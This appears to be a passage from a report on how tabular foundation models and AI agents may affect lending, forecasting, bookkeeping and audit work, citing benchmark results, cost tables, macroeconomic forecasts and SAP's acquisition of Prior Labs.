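Competition could give a lender a strong reason to adopt the better model even if lending as a whole gains little. If most lenders adopt it, they will probably pass some of the saving on to borrowers as lower interest rates. A lender that keeps the old model may then attract the applicants its rivals now refuse.

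A forecast of AI's effect on lending would differ by a fraction of a percent of the money lent, depending on whether tree ensembles or foundation models predict better.

### Predictions that nobody makes today

A model that needs no training could matter more where a company has no model at all. A distributor might have 300 small forecasting problems, such as how much of each product line a warehouse will need next month, or which suppliers will deliver late. The table shows three years of costs and benefits for one such problem, assuming that a decent forecast is worth $1,500 a year and an analyst costs $100 an hour. The analyst hours are invented but plausible.

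| | Tree ensemble built by an analyst | Foundation model, table ready | Foundation model, table has to be assembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours to set up | 40 | 4 | 30 |
| Cost of set-up | $4,000 | $400 | $3,000 |
| Upkeep | $3,000 | $600 | $600 |
| Value of forecasts | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Net result | −$2,500 | +$3,500 | +$900 |

The distributor would lose $2,500 on each of the 300 tree models, so building them would make no sense. With foundation models and tables that are already prepared, it would gain about $1.05 million over the three years. The foundation model would replace a manager's guess, so it doesn't have to beat XGBoost to be worthwhile, and benchmark comparisons with trees are almost irrelevant to this kind of use.

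The plan is at risk if an analyst has to assemble each table from several systems, because the gain then falls to $270,000 (last column).

It therefore matters how much of the set-up work goes into the model and how much into the data, but the people who most often describe this work have something to sell. In *The foundation model revolution for tabular data*, Hutter (2026), who runs Prior Labs, describes months of column building, tuning and maintenance for every new dataset. Kask, whose company owns Prior Labs, says a machine-learning team used to build one model per problem, which could take weeks. In the RelBench study, a foundation model would have saved only some of the data scientist's 12 hours per task, because the tables still had to be linked. AI agents, or software that flattens databases automatically, might save more of that time.

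SAP (2026) has offered TabPFN-3.5 Plus through SAP AI Core, its service for running AI models, since 15 September. It suggests using the model to predict late payments, cash flow, supplier risk and customer churn, with "no training required", and says the model can handle missing values and thousands of product codes without preparation. SAP's customers are a good place to look for new forecasts because their records are already in one vendor's software. But the list of suggested uses doesn't show how many customers have adopted them.

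Futurum Group's *SAP Completes Prior Labs Acquisition to Advance Structured Data AI* reports more than 3 million downloads of TabPFN. Downloads are a weak measure of business use, because a student's download counts as much as a bank's and one automated system can download the software many times. Few of the model's published applications are in financial services. Nobody seems to have published how many forecasts companies now make that they didn't make before, which would settle the question. The argument from low set-up costs is strong, but so far there is little evidence for it.

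### Bookkeeping, reconciliation and audit

A predictive model can estimate whether a customer will pay an invoice late, but somebody still has to record the invoice, match it to the payment and find out why the ledger and the bank statement disagree. Agents built on language models have begun to do this work. Tree ensembles don't do it, so their lead in prediction doesn't help forecast how soon AI will do it.

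Language models are already ahead of people on short, well-defined jobs. Mercor, which supplies experts and test tasks to AI developers, hired 12 licensed accountants to complete four simplified month-end closes. Each task involved finding the right figures in a company's files, doing the calculations and filling in a table. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the accountants, who had around five and a half years of experience, scored about 37% on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts. Each took it less than ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude cost $0.21 for each grading criterion met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants.

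The tasks made the accountants look worse than they are. Experts had originally designed these tasks to defeat AI models. The requirements built on one another, so overlooking a single number could ruin a score. The designers expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. The participants also had no colleagues to ask and had never worked at the companies. But none of this explains a perfect score, and Barton notes that the best models scored below the accountants' average only 18 months earlier.

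Agents do much worse on harder closes. Benchek and colleagues, mostly from Mercor, gave nine models 160 tasks at ten invented companies. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and no model succeeded at 93 of the tasks in any attempt. The best models usually found the right documents but reasoned badly about them. For example, Claude Fable 5 treated a program director's report as a donor's written permission and released a restricted balance of $15,000.

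These results are from July. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now gives a top score of 71.5%, but on 100 tasks instead of 160, so it isn't clear how much of the rise is progress. Benchek and colleagues had also favoured companies whose tasks were difficult for three leading models, so agents would probably score higher on a typical week's bookkeeping.

#### Can an auditor rely on the results?

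*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 45 audit workpapers, the spreadsheets in which auditors check a company's figures against invoices, shipping records and other evidence. Several of the researchers work at Modus, an audit company. The best model passed 69% of individual attempts, but it passed all eight attempts on only 20 of the 45 workpapers (44%).

That drop is much smaller than it would be if every attempt had an independent 69% chance of passing, in which case only about 5% of the workpapers would pass eight times in a row. The model must be reliable on some workpapers and unreliable on others, and an audit firm could find out which are which before deciding what to delegate. The firm would still need to review the work, because a pass covers only about ten selected checks per workpaper.

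Deal analysis requires more judgment. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 21 assignments from private equity and investment banking that each take a professional 27 hours on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score in November, meeting 57.6% of the criteria at a computing cost of $6.73 per assignment. The agents often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, they used the wrong earnings figure to calculate how much a company could borrow. In an acquisition task, the buyer could have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million by moving the closing date. The leading models missed this in every attempt, although in several they noticed that the buyer could choose the date.

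The main obstacle for companies is paying someone who can spot a wrong earnings figure, not the $6.73 for computing. That checking may take a good part of the 27 hours.

#### Agents combined with ordinary software

Ordinary software can help correct some of these errors. *FinBalance* (2026) reports that the best of six language models produced an exactly correct balance sheet in 46% of cases. When the researchers ran the models' journal entries through a simple ledger program and showed them the differences, scores rose by 30 to 33 percentage points for three model families. However, the feedback made smaller models worse at spotting inconsistencies between documents.

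Sometimes older software should do most of the work. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) invented a set of Brazilian companies, created a year of tax filings for each, planted errors in the filings and priced the mistakes made in auditing them. A missed error cost the expected fine or unpaid tax, and a false alarm cost 250 reais of professional time. On clean documents, the best AI agent's mistakes cost 5,699 reais per company, compared with 108 for a program that combined text recognition with fixed rules. On badly scanned documents, the costs were closer, at 5,986 and 4,937 reais.

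In a later version of the test, the cheapest method used an AI model only to transcribe the scanned pages, and fixed rules did the auditing. A company that feeds a network's output to LightGBM divides the work in much the same way. Theodoro and Theodoro call the later results exploratory. The test also used planted errors of 19 known kinds, which are easier for fixed rules to catch than a real company's errors.

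#### Accountants who already use AI

Early results from firms are encouraging. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* describes a field study in which accountants who used AI closed their monthly books 7.5 days faster than those who didn't, with no loss of quality. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, junior staff gained less than senior staff because they were more likely to accept the AI's output even when the software had marked it as uncertain. *AI Use in Accounting Firms Surges 78%* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports 39% higher revenue per employee at firms that actively use AI. Well-run firms may adopt new tools sooner, so AI probably didn't cause all of the difference in closing time or revenue.

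### Four forecasts

Most forecasts of AI's economic effects don't mention tree ensembles, but the evidence on tabular data is still relevant to some of them, depending on what they assume.

The record of tree ensembles weakens a 2018 forecast by the McKinsey Global Institute more than any other. *Notes from the AI Frontier* estimated that deep learning could create $3.5 trillion to $5.8 trillion of value a year. It judged that neural networks would improve on other analytical methods in 69% of the more than 400 possible uses it examined. Much of the value was in marketing, sales and supply chains, where companies keep a lot of their data in tables. The comparisons of 2021 and 2022 went against that judgment for tables. Foundation models have since made it partly right, but their errors are only about 10% lower than those of tuned trees, even on a benchmark that suits them, so the evidence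 is a reason to lower the estimate.

The economist Daron Acemoglu was much more cautious in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect (4.6%) by the average cost saving on them (14.4%). His list of tasks is based mainly on what language models can help with, so his estimate would change little if language models or tabular foundation models beat XGBoost on loan data.

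Acemoglu's estimate of 4.6% assumes that companies will find AI worth its cost for only 23% of the tasks it could affect. In the accounting tests, agents did well-defined work for a fiftieth of the human cost, which suggests that 23% is too low for accounting, at least where the results are easy to check. A higher share for accounting would raise the overall estimate only slightly, because accounting is a small part of the economy.

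In February 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of credit analysts would fall by about 4% between 2023 and 2033, partly because AI would make them more productive. Of the four forecasts, this one covers the work closest to prediction from tables. But a higher AUC would hardly change it, because lenders already score most applicants by computer, and the analysts who remain read accounts, question the figures and write up the case. The DeepFinance results show that agents can now do parts of that work, so the projected fall looks too small, if anything.

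Benchek and colleagues cite a 2026 Harvard Business School analysis that gives accounting 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how easily generative AI can replace human labour. That score doesn't depend on prediction from tables, so nothing in this section gives a reason to change it. A score near the middle also fits tests in which agents do simplified accounting closes perfectly but rarely complete difficult ones.

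Forecasters may count the same gain twice. For years, companies have had most of the benefit of automated credit scoring, fraud detection and demand planning. A forecast that counts the full value of those predictions as part of AI's future contribution is too high, whether or not foundation models overtake tree ensembles.

### Who is paying for tabular models?

Stan (2026) reports in *SAP's EUR 1bn bet on AI is about tables, not chatbots* that SAP completed its purchase of Prior Labs in July 2026, after regulators approved it. Tech.eu (2026) calls it a €1 billion deal, but SAP did not disclose the terms when it announced the purchase. The figure comes from SAP's plan to invest "more than €1 billion" in the laboratory over four years. That is a very large sum for research on tables, but at about €250 million a year it is less than 1% of SAP's 2024 revenue of roughly €34 billion.

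Hutter told Tech.eu that he sold Prior Labs because the next advances require better data environments, places to deploy the models and long-term research funding. Prior Labs had reached the top of TabArena largely with artificial tables, so his interest in business data suggests that he expects the next step to require more than artificial tables.

SAP also seems to expect predictors and agents to work together. Tredger (2026), in *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule*, reports that the company presented its latest tabular model in October as one of several tools for building agents. For example, an agent that handles unpaid invoices could use the tabular model to predict which customers are likely to pay late, then write to them.

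Google, Amazon and NVIDIA have built tabular models too. Jingang Qu, lead author of TabICLv2, and Valter Hudovernik, lead author of KumoRFM-2, co-wrote NVIDIA's announcement of Kumo-Tabular, so people behind two of the leading designs now work on the same model.

All this spending shows that well-informed companies expect tabular models to be useful. It is weaker evidence that the models will beat trees, because each company can profit whether or not they do. Google and Amazon rent out computing and storage. NVIDIA sells graphics cards, which foundation models usually need and tree ensembles don't. SAP can make its existing software more attractive to customers who have never built a model, even if banks keep XGBoost for their largest tables.

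The adoption figures for finance have a similar limitation. Huang and colleagues cite a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 71% of financial firms reported adopting generative AI. A bank whose staff use a chatbot to draft emails would count towards the 71%, whatever model it uses to approve loans.

SAP's announcement of TabPFN-3.5 Plus doesn't name any customers or report any savings. The model has been available through SAP AI Core for less than three months, which is too short a time to judge its predictions about most loans.
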